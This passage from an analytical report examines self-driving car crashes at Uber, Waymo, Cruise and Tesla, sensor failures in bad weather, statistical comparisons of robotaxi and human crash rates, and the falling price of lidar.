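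Uber later changed how the software combined sensor data and used an object's history. It told the NTSB that the new version would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own assessment, made after its engineers knew what had gone wrong. But both it and the NTSB's timeline indicate that the main technical failure was in how the software interpreted the sensor data.

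The crash shows that lidar is not enough for safe driving, although it gave the software plenty of time to respond. The sensors may also have contributed to the software's changing label, because sharper data could have kept it steadier. Even so, better tracking could have made those changes much less dangerous.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have also hit things they had detected. In May 2024 an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the software could give a pole a low "damage score", which underestimated the harm a collision would cause. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the part of the alley where cars could drive. Waymo recalled 672 cars and updated both the software and the maps.

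A score of this kind keeps a car from stopping for every leaf or empty bag. But a wrong score is as dangerous as a missed detection, because the software can detect a pole and still choose a path through it.

Waymo's May 2025 recall of 1,212 cars, over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, is harder to classify. A hanging chain is thin enough to fall between lidar beams, so some cars may have failed to detect one. Others may have detected a barrier but judged that they could drive through it, as with the pole. NHTSA had described some of the objects as clearly visible and said a competent driver would be expected to avoid them, but that doesn't show whether the software detected them.

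The December 2025 recall over school buses involved a clearer failure of judgement. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could slow down or stop for such a bus and then drive past it while children might be crossing. A car that stops for a bus has detected it, so the error was probably in reading the signals or deciding when to go. Lidar can measure the position of the stop arm, but the car needs its cameras to tell whether the red lights are flashing. Austin's school district reported more violations after Waymo updated its software, which suggests the first fix was incomplete.

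Tesla has problems of this kind too. Electrek reports that NHTSA is separately investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas using FSD broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights or crossing into opposing lanes. Some of these cars may have failed to detect a light, but lidar could not have detected its colour.

### Cruise's mistake after the impact

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

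Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In its recall report, the company blamed the collision detection software, which could misclassify a crash and make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. One of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software failed to keep track of her.

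This was partly a failure to detect her, since the car had lost track of where she was. But it had detected that it hit something, and it could have stayed still until someone checked. Pulling over is normally a reasonable way for a driverless car to reach a safe stop, but here it greatly increased the harm.

Cruise's car carried cameras, radar and lidar. An extra sensor under the car might have helped, but so might a simple rule not to move after hitting a person until the software had located that person.

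### Tests with deliberately degraded sensors

Researchers can study sensing failures more systematically by degrading a car's sensor data and observing how the car drives. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) did this with a Volkswagen Passat. It tested 41 ways of altering camera images, including artificial fog, glare and raindrops, and 31 ways of altering lidar data.

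The team first applied the changes to recorded data, then checked that the car's computer could apply them quickly enough. Finally, it altered the live data while the car drove along a real 450 m street with curves, parked cars, a 30 km/h speed limit and no lane markings. The camera system was a small end-to-end model that had learned to steer from 150 drives. The modular lidar system grouped nearby points into objects, put boxes around them and passed the boxes to a separate planner.

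Some changes that barely affected the camera model's average error on recorded data made the real car steer unstably, leave its lane or collide with something. One likely reason is that small errors build up on the road, as they do in closed-loop simulation. At 30 km/h, a car pointing one degree off course drifts about 73 cm sideways in five seconds.

Degraded lidar data had a more consistent effect. The system detected fewer objects but still located the rest fairly accurately. The number of missed objects only weakly predicted whether the car would fail, presumably because missing a parked car matters much more when it is in the planned path.

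The tests support the earlier doubts about benchmark scores, but they don't show whether cameras or lidar cope better with bad weather. The two systems had different software and different tasks, and the team tested them on slightly different routes. The camera model was also far simpler than Tesla's. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it further on altered images, which made it more robust to rain, glare and sensor artefacts without making it worse in normal conditions. That suggests software can recover some of the performance lost in bad weather, as long as the image still contains useful information.

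### How lidar fails in rain, fog and dirt

Detailed physical models of bad weather were too slow to run in the moving car, so the team used a simpler one for lidar. The probability that a point at distance d survives is

P(d) = e^(−αd),

where α depends on how severe the weather is. Suppose α is 0.02 per metre. About 61% of the points survive at 25 m, 37% at 50 m and 14% at 100 m. A pedestrian who would normally return 20 points at 100 m returns about three, which the software may discard as noise.

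The model also adds false points close to the car, to imitate reflections from droplets and snowflakes. If the software treats them as real, the car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there. If it filters them too aggressively, it may also remove points from a real pedestrian. Lidar software has the same kind of trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards as Tesla's degradation detection system.

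Unlike fog, a patch of mud on the cover of a camera or lidar blocks the same directions however far away an object is. Software can detect a region that stays blank as the scene moves past, but a thin film that weakens the whole signal is harder to identify. Moisture can also form inside the sensor, where a wiper can't reach it. Electrek says this happens in Tesla's camera housings and that the system sometimes fails to detect it, but gives no figures.

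### Knowing when to slow down

In bad weather, a car has to detect as much as possible and estimate its sensors' current range. Dolgov's dust-storm recording shows lidar helping with detection, but doesn't show how well a Waymo recognises that its lidar is failing.

A car that can detect how far it sees can make up for much of a weakness in its sight by slowing down. Suppose a car can see only 30 m ahead, brakes at 7 m/s² and takes half a second to react. If it accounts for its limited range, it can drive at up to about 39 mph and still stop before hitting a stationary object. If it treats the road beyond 30 m as clear and continues at 67 mph, it will hit that object at about 59 mph, even after braking.

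A car with weak sensors is also safer if it recognises conditions it can't handle, but stopping for them delays its passengers. A camera-only robotaxi that reliably detects glare and pulls over could be very safe in glare, but it would provide poor service on a sunny evening. A car with better sensors could keep driving for longer, though it would still need to recognise conditions beyond its limits, as a Waymo did when it pulled over in dense San Francisco fog.

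A supervised Tesla needs this ability to warn its owner in time, and a robotaxi needs it to decide when to slow down or stop. The nine crashes are therefore a serious warning about Tesla's robotaxis, which use the same kind of sensor. But they don't show how often a robotaxi would crash, because it may have newer software, respond more cautiously to glare, or operate in an area that avoids the worst conditions.

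Combining different kinds of sensor helps a car both detect objects and notice when a sensor is failing. If a radar tracks a moving vehicle 60 m ahead and the cameras detect nothing, the software can register the vehicle and flag that the cameras may be failing. Radar helps less with stopped vehicles. A camera-only system can compare images from overlapping cameras or check whether an object has vanished between frames, but fog is likely to affect all of its cameras at once.

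### Why these crashes can't be counted up

These cases can't show what share of crashes comes from each kind of failure, because regulators choose them for being serious or sharing a suspected defect. NHTSA's visibility investigation includes only crashes in reduced visibility, so every case in it would involve poor visibility even if such crashes were a tiny fraction of the total. Comparing its nine crashes with the 58 incidents in the traffic-law investigation would also be misleading.

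Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The cars may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there or stopped for some other reason, but Tesla redacted the explanation in both crash reports.

Other crashes may never enter the data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and the company's automated reporting system then receives nothing.

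Even a random sample would need to be much larger. If investigators found a failure to detect an object in six of ten randomly chosen crashes, the true share could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. They would also have to agree on how to count a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software lost its record of Herzberg's earlier movement, the system delayed braking, and the operator was watching her phone.

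The share of crashes that come from misjudgement can mislead people about how much lidar helps. Suppose a camera-only car has ten crashes from missed objects and ten from misjudged ones over a certain distance. Adding lidar prevents nine of the missed-object crashes and changes nothing else. Ten of the remaining 11 crashes, or 91%, come from misjudgement. Someone who looked only at those 11 might conclude that sensors hardly matter, although lidar had prevented almost half of the original crashes.

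## What the road safety records of Waymo and Tesla can show

To judge how safe a car is, we need a count of every crash of a certain kind, the number of miles driven, and a fair comparison. Waymo's record is now long enough to show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla's driverless record is promising but too short to rank Tesla against Waymo.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares its number of crashes with a human benchmark, the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in comparable places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

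| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 180. They would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death, and Waymo had three. Because three is a small count, Waymo's true rate of these crashes could plausibly be as high as 0.03 per million miles, which would still be about 85% below the human benchmark. This category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show on its own that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

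The gap between Waymo and the benchmark varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Intersections account for nearly half of Waymo's total reduction in crashes. People often crash there because they run a light, misjudge a gap or look at a phone. A computer that obeys signals and never gets distracted would avoid many of those crashes with almost any set of sensors, so much of Waymo's advantage over humans may have little to do with lidar.

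### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. From these they keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which don't include freeways. Then they make three choices that affect the result.

The human crash rates used for comparison count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

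The benchmark for injury crashes also includes an estimate of those not reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. Dividing by 0.68 to account for them raises the benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The figures for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction.

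Finally, the researchers weight the benchmark by where Waymo drives. If a city has six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and residents do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result then depends on how well the researchers can estimate risk in each district.

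The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Waymo's researchers have found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo does more late-night driving than the average person, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. If it does less, the benchmark is too high and overstates that advantage.

### The insurance institute's count

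The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo quotes IIHS's chief research officer on a list of "research partners", but IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count.

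The researchers used reports that self-driving companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles.

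Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The choice of which crashes to count adds uncertainty, because someone at IIHS had to decide which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. Waymo supplied the mileage. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because the law doesn't require companies to publish their miles, and at the time only Waymo did.

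IIHS found a 35% advantage for Waymo in San Francisco, much smaller than the 90% Waymo reports for injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods, and IIHS's includes crashes without injuries. Waymo's adjustment for location may also explain some of the difference. The evidence that Waymo has an advantage looks solid, but the exact percentage depends on the method.

### Objections to the comparison

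Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study, published a few months later, weakens his objection but doesn't remove it, because an equivalent trip means one on the same streets at the same hour in the same weather, and neither Waymo nor IIHS can match human mileage that closely.

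Another objection is that a taxi service should be compared with taxi drivers, who may be safer than the public. Waymo replies that no public records of crashes and mileage for taxis or ride-hailing cover a wide range of crash types. That is a fair reason for using the general population, but it leaves open how Waymo compares with taxi drivers. To match Waymo, taxi drivers would need about 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, which seems a lot to expect from experience alone.

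The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone. Waymo has compared its software's collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't turn that into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentive and unimpaired. The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since that is who they would replace. The comparison is less useful in the argument over sensors, because doing better than a distracted human doesn't show that a car needs lidar.

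### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla has three safety records, the largest of which covers owners supervising FSD. The company's headline claim is nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter analysis of federal crash reports.

Tesla estimates the human crash rate from total US mileage and the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla says this is the closest official match to its own definition of a major collision, but a car can also be towed after a fairly mild crash. If the US figure includes crashes that Tesla would not count as major, the estimate overstates the human rate. The official data also doesn't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla splits the US average using the pattern it finds in its own manually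 driven cars.

It considers those cars the better comparison because the same equipment records their crashes. But owners decide when to turn FSD on and may use it mostly on easy stretches of road. The driver is also there to prevent crashes, so the result measures the driver and the computer together. Senator Markey's office has published a letter that says Tesla's reporting gives "a distorted picture of FSD safety". The letter cites a critique by the safety engineer Philip Koopman.

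Raw crash counts can make Tesla's driver-assistance software look more dangerous than it is, because more owners using it for more miles would raise the totals even if it were getting safer. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most in any month, and four were fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths and how much of the federal record Tesla has redacted.

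The type of driving has changed too. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. If the crash rate off the highway is four times the highway rate, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 9% even if the software stayed the same.

### Robotaxis with safety monitors

Tesla's second record begins in June 2025, when it opened its Austin robotaxi service with an employee in each car. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) draws on reports that Tesla sent to NHTSA. An outside estimate of about 800,000 miles driven gives one crash every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares this rate with Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers of one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

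That fourfold gap is mostly meaningless, because robotaxi companies have to report bumps that people would ignore. IIHS found that 22% of crashes across the industry were serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with the roughly 4.0 that IIHS's results imply for human drivers. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles.

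Tesla at first redacted its descriptions of these crashes, then published them all. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces them up to March 2026. In seven cases, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla touched a stationary object, such as a metal chain, a trailer hitch or an electrical pole. Of the other two, one involved a dog and the other a car reversing out of a parking aisle.

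Electrek suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped with the stationary objects. Ultrasonic sensors might have, since they work best very close to the car, and several of these collisions happened there at walking pace. But one of the eight collisions started with a punctured tyre, and in two a person was driving the car remotely. Waymo also had to recall cars that carried lidar and radar after collisions with chains and a pole.

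This record can't show how the cars would have performed without monitors, because the monitors could stop the cars and the descriptions cover only the crashes they failed to prevent.

### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Its driverless mileage was tiny at first and then grew very quickly.

| Up to | Miles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 | Driverless |
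| Early September | 1 million | Driverless |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | Driverless |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | Tesla's first robotaxi safety report |
| 2 December | 10 million | May include supervised miles |

The July figure comes from Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, the early September figure from Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and the next from Motorhead. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that Tesla didn't explain what the December total covers. If it covers only driverless miles, Tesla must have averaged over a million a week after 18 October, almost twice its best week until then. That is possible for a fleet growing so fast, but it isn't safe to assume, so 3.1 million is the better figure for calculating crash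 rates.

Tesla published the safety report on 22 October. An automatically generated summary by DoNews says Tesla's robotaxis had driven 4.99 million km (about 3.1 million miles) in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have nine injury crashes and four crashes that set off airbags over that distance. The mileage roughly fits the driverless totals from September, though Motorhead says Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides in California.

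In the federal reports, Motorhead counted 24 driverless incidents from May to September, including one injury that required a hospital visit. That injury conflicts with Tesla's claim of no injuries. The number of incidents doesn't contradict Tesla, because most could have been minor or another driver's fault. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two incidents from mid-June to mid-July in which a human driver hit a stationary Tesla.

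NHTSA's form asks for the highest injury severity that anyone alleges, and Tesla's safety report may use a stricter definition, which could explain the difference. Waymo includes alleged injuries in its own rate, so a fair comparison should include Tesla's alleged injuries too.

The crash may also belong in a different category. Loynds (2026) says in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that four of the eight Cybercab crashes were driverless, and that a 5 mph crash in Austin led to a minor injury and a hospital visit. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both Cybercab injury crashes to high-speed tests with a test driver aboard. NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes misreported which level of automation a car was using. The hospital visit in Motorhead's count could also be from a different crash, in a Model Y. The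 original federal report would settle this, but until someone matches it to Tesla's list, it is sensible to calculate the rate both ways.

### Crashes under remote driving

Some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was steering. Motorhead counts five, two from before the cars went driverless and three since. In at least four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. ArenaEV describes a third case, in Houston, where a car hit a tree stump at 2 mph while an operator was helping it out of a dead end.

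Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the car, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. A car that stops safely and then waits for help has done what Level 4 requires, so Tesla's use of remote driving doesn't by itself mean that its cars fall short of that level.

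These crashes show little about how dangerous remote driving is. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well would not have produced a crash report. The crashes also show little about Tesla's perception software, since a human was making the decisions. They should still count toward the service's crash rate, because a passenger can be hurt whether a person or the software is driving.

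### What 3.1 million miles can rule out

If injury crashes happen independently at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of having none in M million miles is e^(−rM). Live in the Future applied this formula to Tesla's July claim and found that human drivers would have had about a 35% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an incident, so a clean record over that distance was very weak evidence of safety.

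At 3.1 million miles, the same calculation is much more favourable to Tesla. The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of no injury crashes solves e^(−3.1r) = 0.05, so r is about 0.97. If there was one crash, the bound comes from the chance of having zero or one:

e^(−3.1r)(1 + 3.1r) = 0.05.

This gives 1.53. More crashes would raise it further:

| Injury crashes in 3.1 million miles | 95% upper bound per million miles |
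|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 2.50 |

Tesla's own human benchmark of nine crashes works out at about 2.9 per million miles, so every row of the table is below the human rate. If Tesla's mileage is right and its reports are complete, its driverless cars probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. This is evidence for a camera-only service. It is a little weaker if the count stops at the end of September, as Motorhead's does, because one crash in two million miles gives an upper bound of about 2.4 per million miles.

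The comparison with Waymo is much less clear. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would be expected to have about two in 3.1 million miles, with about a one in eight chance of having none. So neither zero crashes nor one would show which company's cars are safer. If Tesla's true rate were double Waymo's, it would take about 13 million driverless miles to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

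Tesla has driven too few miles for a comparison of serious-injury crashes. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would average 0.65 such crashes over the same distance and would have none about half the time. Tesla would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without one to show that it was doing better than people. Waymo's reductions in injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta were statistically significant by 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

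All these bounds allow only for chance, not for missing reports, benchmarks from roads unlike the ones the fleet drives on, or new software versions. A fleet that has just tripled may also be driving in places where it has little experience, so its past rate may be a poor guide to the next few million miles.

### Austin as the closest match

Comparing the companies in one city removes some of these problems. Waymo had driven 21.1 million rider-only miles in Austin by June 2026, with about 11 injury crashes. That is 0.52 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.25 there. IIHS found that Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but its study period ended in 2024, when Waymo had barely started there, and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small.

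Tesla's Austin mileage is harder to establish. Lambert reports that in its best week Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles across all its cities, including 438,000 (78%) in Austin. If Austin had the same share of Tesla's 3.1 million total miles, it would account for about 2.4 million. The upper bound on Tesla's injury crash rate there would then be about 1.2 per million miles with no injury crashes, or about 2.0 with one. Both bounds are below the human benchmark and above Waymo's rate. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have more than a one in four chance of driving 2.4 million miles without an injury crash.

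Even within Austin, the two fleets haven't done the same driving:

- Tesla's driverless cars in Austin had an 11 pm curfew before the company moved to a 24-hour service, as Loynds reports. They therefore largely missed the late-night hours, when crash rates are generally higher.
- Waymo's figures end in June 2026, while most of Tesla's driverless miles came after that.
- The service areas differ, and Tesla's has recently grown to include the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.
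- Waymo uses Jaguars. Tesla uses the Model Y and, since September, the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified it.

Some of these problems could be fixed. Tesla now reports its mileage weekly, and Waymo publishes its figures about three months after each quarter ends. By early 2027, researchers should be able to compare the two companies' records for the same months in the same city, with Tesla's cars running all night. If both companies also published miles by hour and type of road, researchers could compare similar driving directly.

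### Why a clear gap would not isolate lidar

Suppose the comparison finds that Waymo has a quarter as many injury crashes per mile as Tesla. Lidar could be the reason, but so could other differences between the companies. Waymo has more detailed maps, almost 90 times as many driverless miles, a different approach to remote help and its own rules for when to release software. The cars may also choose different speeds and avoid different streets. If four of these differences each cut crashes by 30%, together they would leave 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the original number, which would account for the whole gap even if lidar had no effect.

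Equal crash rates wouldn't show that lidar is useless either. Tesla could match Waymo by driving on easier roads or stopping more readily, and adding lidar might still reduce its crashes.

The cleanest test would be for one company to run identical cars on the same streets, with lidar switched off in a random half and software trained for each version. If Waymo ran this test and switching off lidar doubled its injury-crash rate from 0.67 per million miles, each half of the fleet would need to drive about 35 million miles to have a four in five chance of detecting the increase. That would take about four months at the 3.9 million rider-only miles a week that Waymo's fleet averaged from April to June. If the rate rose by only a quarter, each half would need about 420 million miles, well over Waymo's entire record to date.

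## How the price of lidar changed the choice

Nobody has published a test that isolates lidar's effect on crashes, so a company has to decide whether an uncertain safety benefit is worth the price. In the late 2000s, one top lidar cost about $75,000. Chinese carmakers now pay $200 or less for a simpler one. Cameras are still cheaper, but the difference is now so small that it hardly matters to a robotaxi company, though it matters more to a company that sells millions of cheap cars.

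### From $75,000 to under $200

Google paid $75,000 in 2009 for the Velodyne lidar model used in the 2007 race, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Might Have Just Made Autonomous Vehicles Much More Affordable*. Velodyne later added smaller models. Mobility Engineering's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future* gives prices of about $80,000 for 64 beams, $40,000 for 32 and $8,000 for 16, and calls this a tenfold drop in seven years. But the cheapest model had a quarter as many beams as the most expensive, so the price per beam fell by a factor of 2.5, from $1,250 to $500.

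Velodyne's 16-beam model, the Puck, went on sale in September 2014 at $7,999, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Breaking Through the Price Barrier for LiDAR Sensors* (2014). In January 2018 Velodyne halved the price to $4,000. This cut is a clearer sign of progress because the sensor was the same. Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment* (2018) reports that the company's founder, David Hall, credited a surge in demand that had led Velodyne to expand production.

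Google's project stopped using Velodyne's lidars in 2012 and designed its own, according to Fortune (2017). In January 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in Detroit that this had cut the cost of a top lidar by more than 90%, Inverse reports. Business Insider's *Google just made a big move to bring down the cost* puts the new cost at roughly $7,500 per sensor, when Velodyne was charging $8,000 to $30,000.

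Those figures aren't quite comparable, because Krafcik gave a cost and Velodyne charged a price, which has to cover development as well as parts. If a lidar takes $50 million to develop, that adds $50,000 to each sensor in a run of 1,000, but only $500 in a run of 100,000. A company with a small robotaxi fleet therefore saves much less than 90% by designing its own lidar, unless the fleet grows.

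Announced prices are even weaker evidence. Engadget (2020) reported that Velodyne planned to sell a small lidar for about $100, and that a rival had promised a $1,000 lidar for 2022. According to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*, the Chinese company Hesai started work on a $500 lidar in 2022 and struggled to go lower until it began making its own lasers, receivers and drivers. Its ATX model then went into mass production at $200.

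Hesai's customers paid an average of $199 per lidar in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% less in yuan than a year earlier. The company shipped 729,673 lidars that quarter and received $145.2 million for them, according to 禾赛科技's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

This average combines two very different markets. Hesai's finance chief said that robot-related products brought in over half of the quarter's revenue (刘, 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*). The 638,055 lidars for driver assistance must therefore have averaged less than about $125 each, and those for robots at least $720.

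| Date | Lidar | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Velodyne, 64 beams | $75,000 | Price to Google |
| 2014 | Velodyne, 16 beams | $7,999 | List price |
| 2017 | Waymo's own | Under $7,500 | Implied cost |
| 2018 | Velodyne, 16 beams | $4,000 | List price |
| 2025 | Hesai ATX | $200 | Maker's stated price |
| July to September 2026 | Hesai, driver assistance | Under $125 | Average revenue per unit |

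The first and last rows describe different products. The old Velodyne scanned all around the car, while a typical driver-assistance lidar faces forward. If each covers 120 degrees, a car needs three for a full circle. At $200 each, they would cost $600, still less than 1% of the 2009 price.

Hesai made a profit in the quarter at these prices, keeping 41% of its revenue after production costs. Its rival RoboSense lost money while its average revenue per lidar fell by about half in a year, to roughly $160, so some of the lowest prices in the market may not last.

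### What the sensor price leaves out

Waymo's sixth-generation hardware costs under $20,000 per car, less than half as much as the previous generation, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). Electrek describes the figure as an expected cost that excludes the vehicle. Waymo itself wrote in 2024 only of a "significantly reduced cost". The total covers cameras, radars and computing as well as the lidars.

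The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for a complete Ojai, against roughly $200,000 for the Jaguar. The Ojai's base vehicle reportedly costs $38,000. After adding $20,000 for the driving hardware, $67,000 remains unexplained, though installation, testing and import costs may account for some of it. On these estimates, free sensors and computers would cut the car's cost by at most 16%.

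Cheap lidars can also be expensive to replace. RoboSense set aside 118.7 million yuan in the third quarter to replace the lidars in one carmaker's vehicles, according to 凤凰网's *速腾聚创销量暴增210%毛利率却只剩3.7%* (2026). That is about $31 for each lidar it sold that quarter, nearly a fifth of the average price. The expense cut RoboSense's gross margin from about 21% to 3.7%.

In August 2026 Geely recalled 92,915 cars because a fault in a supplier's manufacturing process might have damaged a power chip inside the lidar. RoboSense has not linked its provision to that recall, but according to public information it supplied the lidar for the affected Lynk & Co models, which make up most of the total. Cameras can have faulty chips too, but each extra type of sensor gives a carmaker another part it may have to replace in tens of thousands of cars.

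### Cost per mile

A robotaxi might drive 300,000 miles in its life. At the Waymo fleet's recent pace of roughly 1,300 miles per car per week, that would take about four and a half years. A private car might cover 120,000 miles over ten years, with its owner using driver assistance for perhaps a quarter of them. The added cost of lidar per mile would then be:

| Added cost per car | Robotaxi, all miles | Private car, all miles | Private car, assisted miles |
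|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.3 cents | 8.3 cents | 33 cents |
| $1,000 | 0.33 cents | 0.83 cents | 3.3 cents |
| $200 | 0.07 cents | 0.17 cents | 0.67 cents |

Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. *More On Robotaxis* (dshr, 2026) cites a Hunter College report that Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger. A $10,000 addition to the cost of a car therefore adds 5.7 cents per passenger mile, and a $1,000 addition adds 0.57 cents. If passengers pay $3 a mile, those amounts are about 2% and 0.2% of the fare.

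At those prices, labour can cost more than the lidar. If the extra sensors need five more minutes of cleaning and checking a day, at $30 an hour, the work costs $2.50 a day, or 1.3 cents a mile. That is four times the per-mile cost of a $1,000 lidar. A company trying to cut the cost of sensor fusion may now save more by fitting a good automatic wiper than by buying a cheaper lidar.

### Why the same price matters more to a carmaker

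A robotaxi company pays for both its sensors and its crashes. Suppose an injury crash costs it $100,000 in claims, repairs and lost business. To pay for itself over 300,000 miles, a $10,000 lidar system would have to prevent 0.33 injury crashes per million miles, which is half of Waymo's present rate. A $1,000 system would have to prevent only 0.033, or 5% of that rate. An operator could reasonably buy the cheaper system without strong evidence that it prevents crashes.

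A carmaker pays for the lidar, but owners and their insurers pay for most of the crashes. The carmaker recovers the cost only if buyers will pay more for the car or choose it over a rival. If it earns $2,000 on each car, a $1,000 lidar takes half the profit and a $125 lidar takes about 6%. Across a million cars, the $1,000 lidar costs $1 billion and the $125 lidar costs $125 million. Even $125 million is enough for a finance department to ask whether the lidar increases sales.

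Tesla has another reason to care about the price of lidar. Its fleet-data argument depends on customers' cars carrying the same sensors as its robotaxis. Tesla could add lidar to the robotaxis alone for very little money, but the two fleets would then produce different data.

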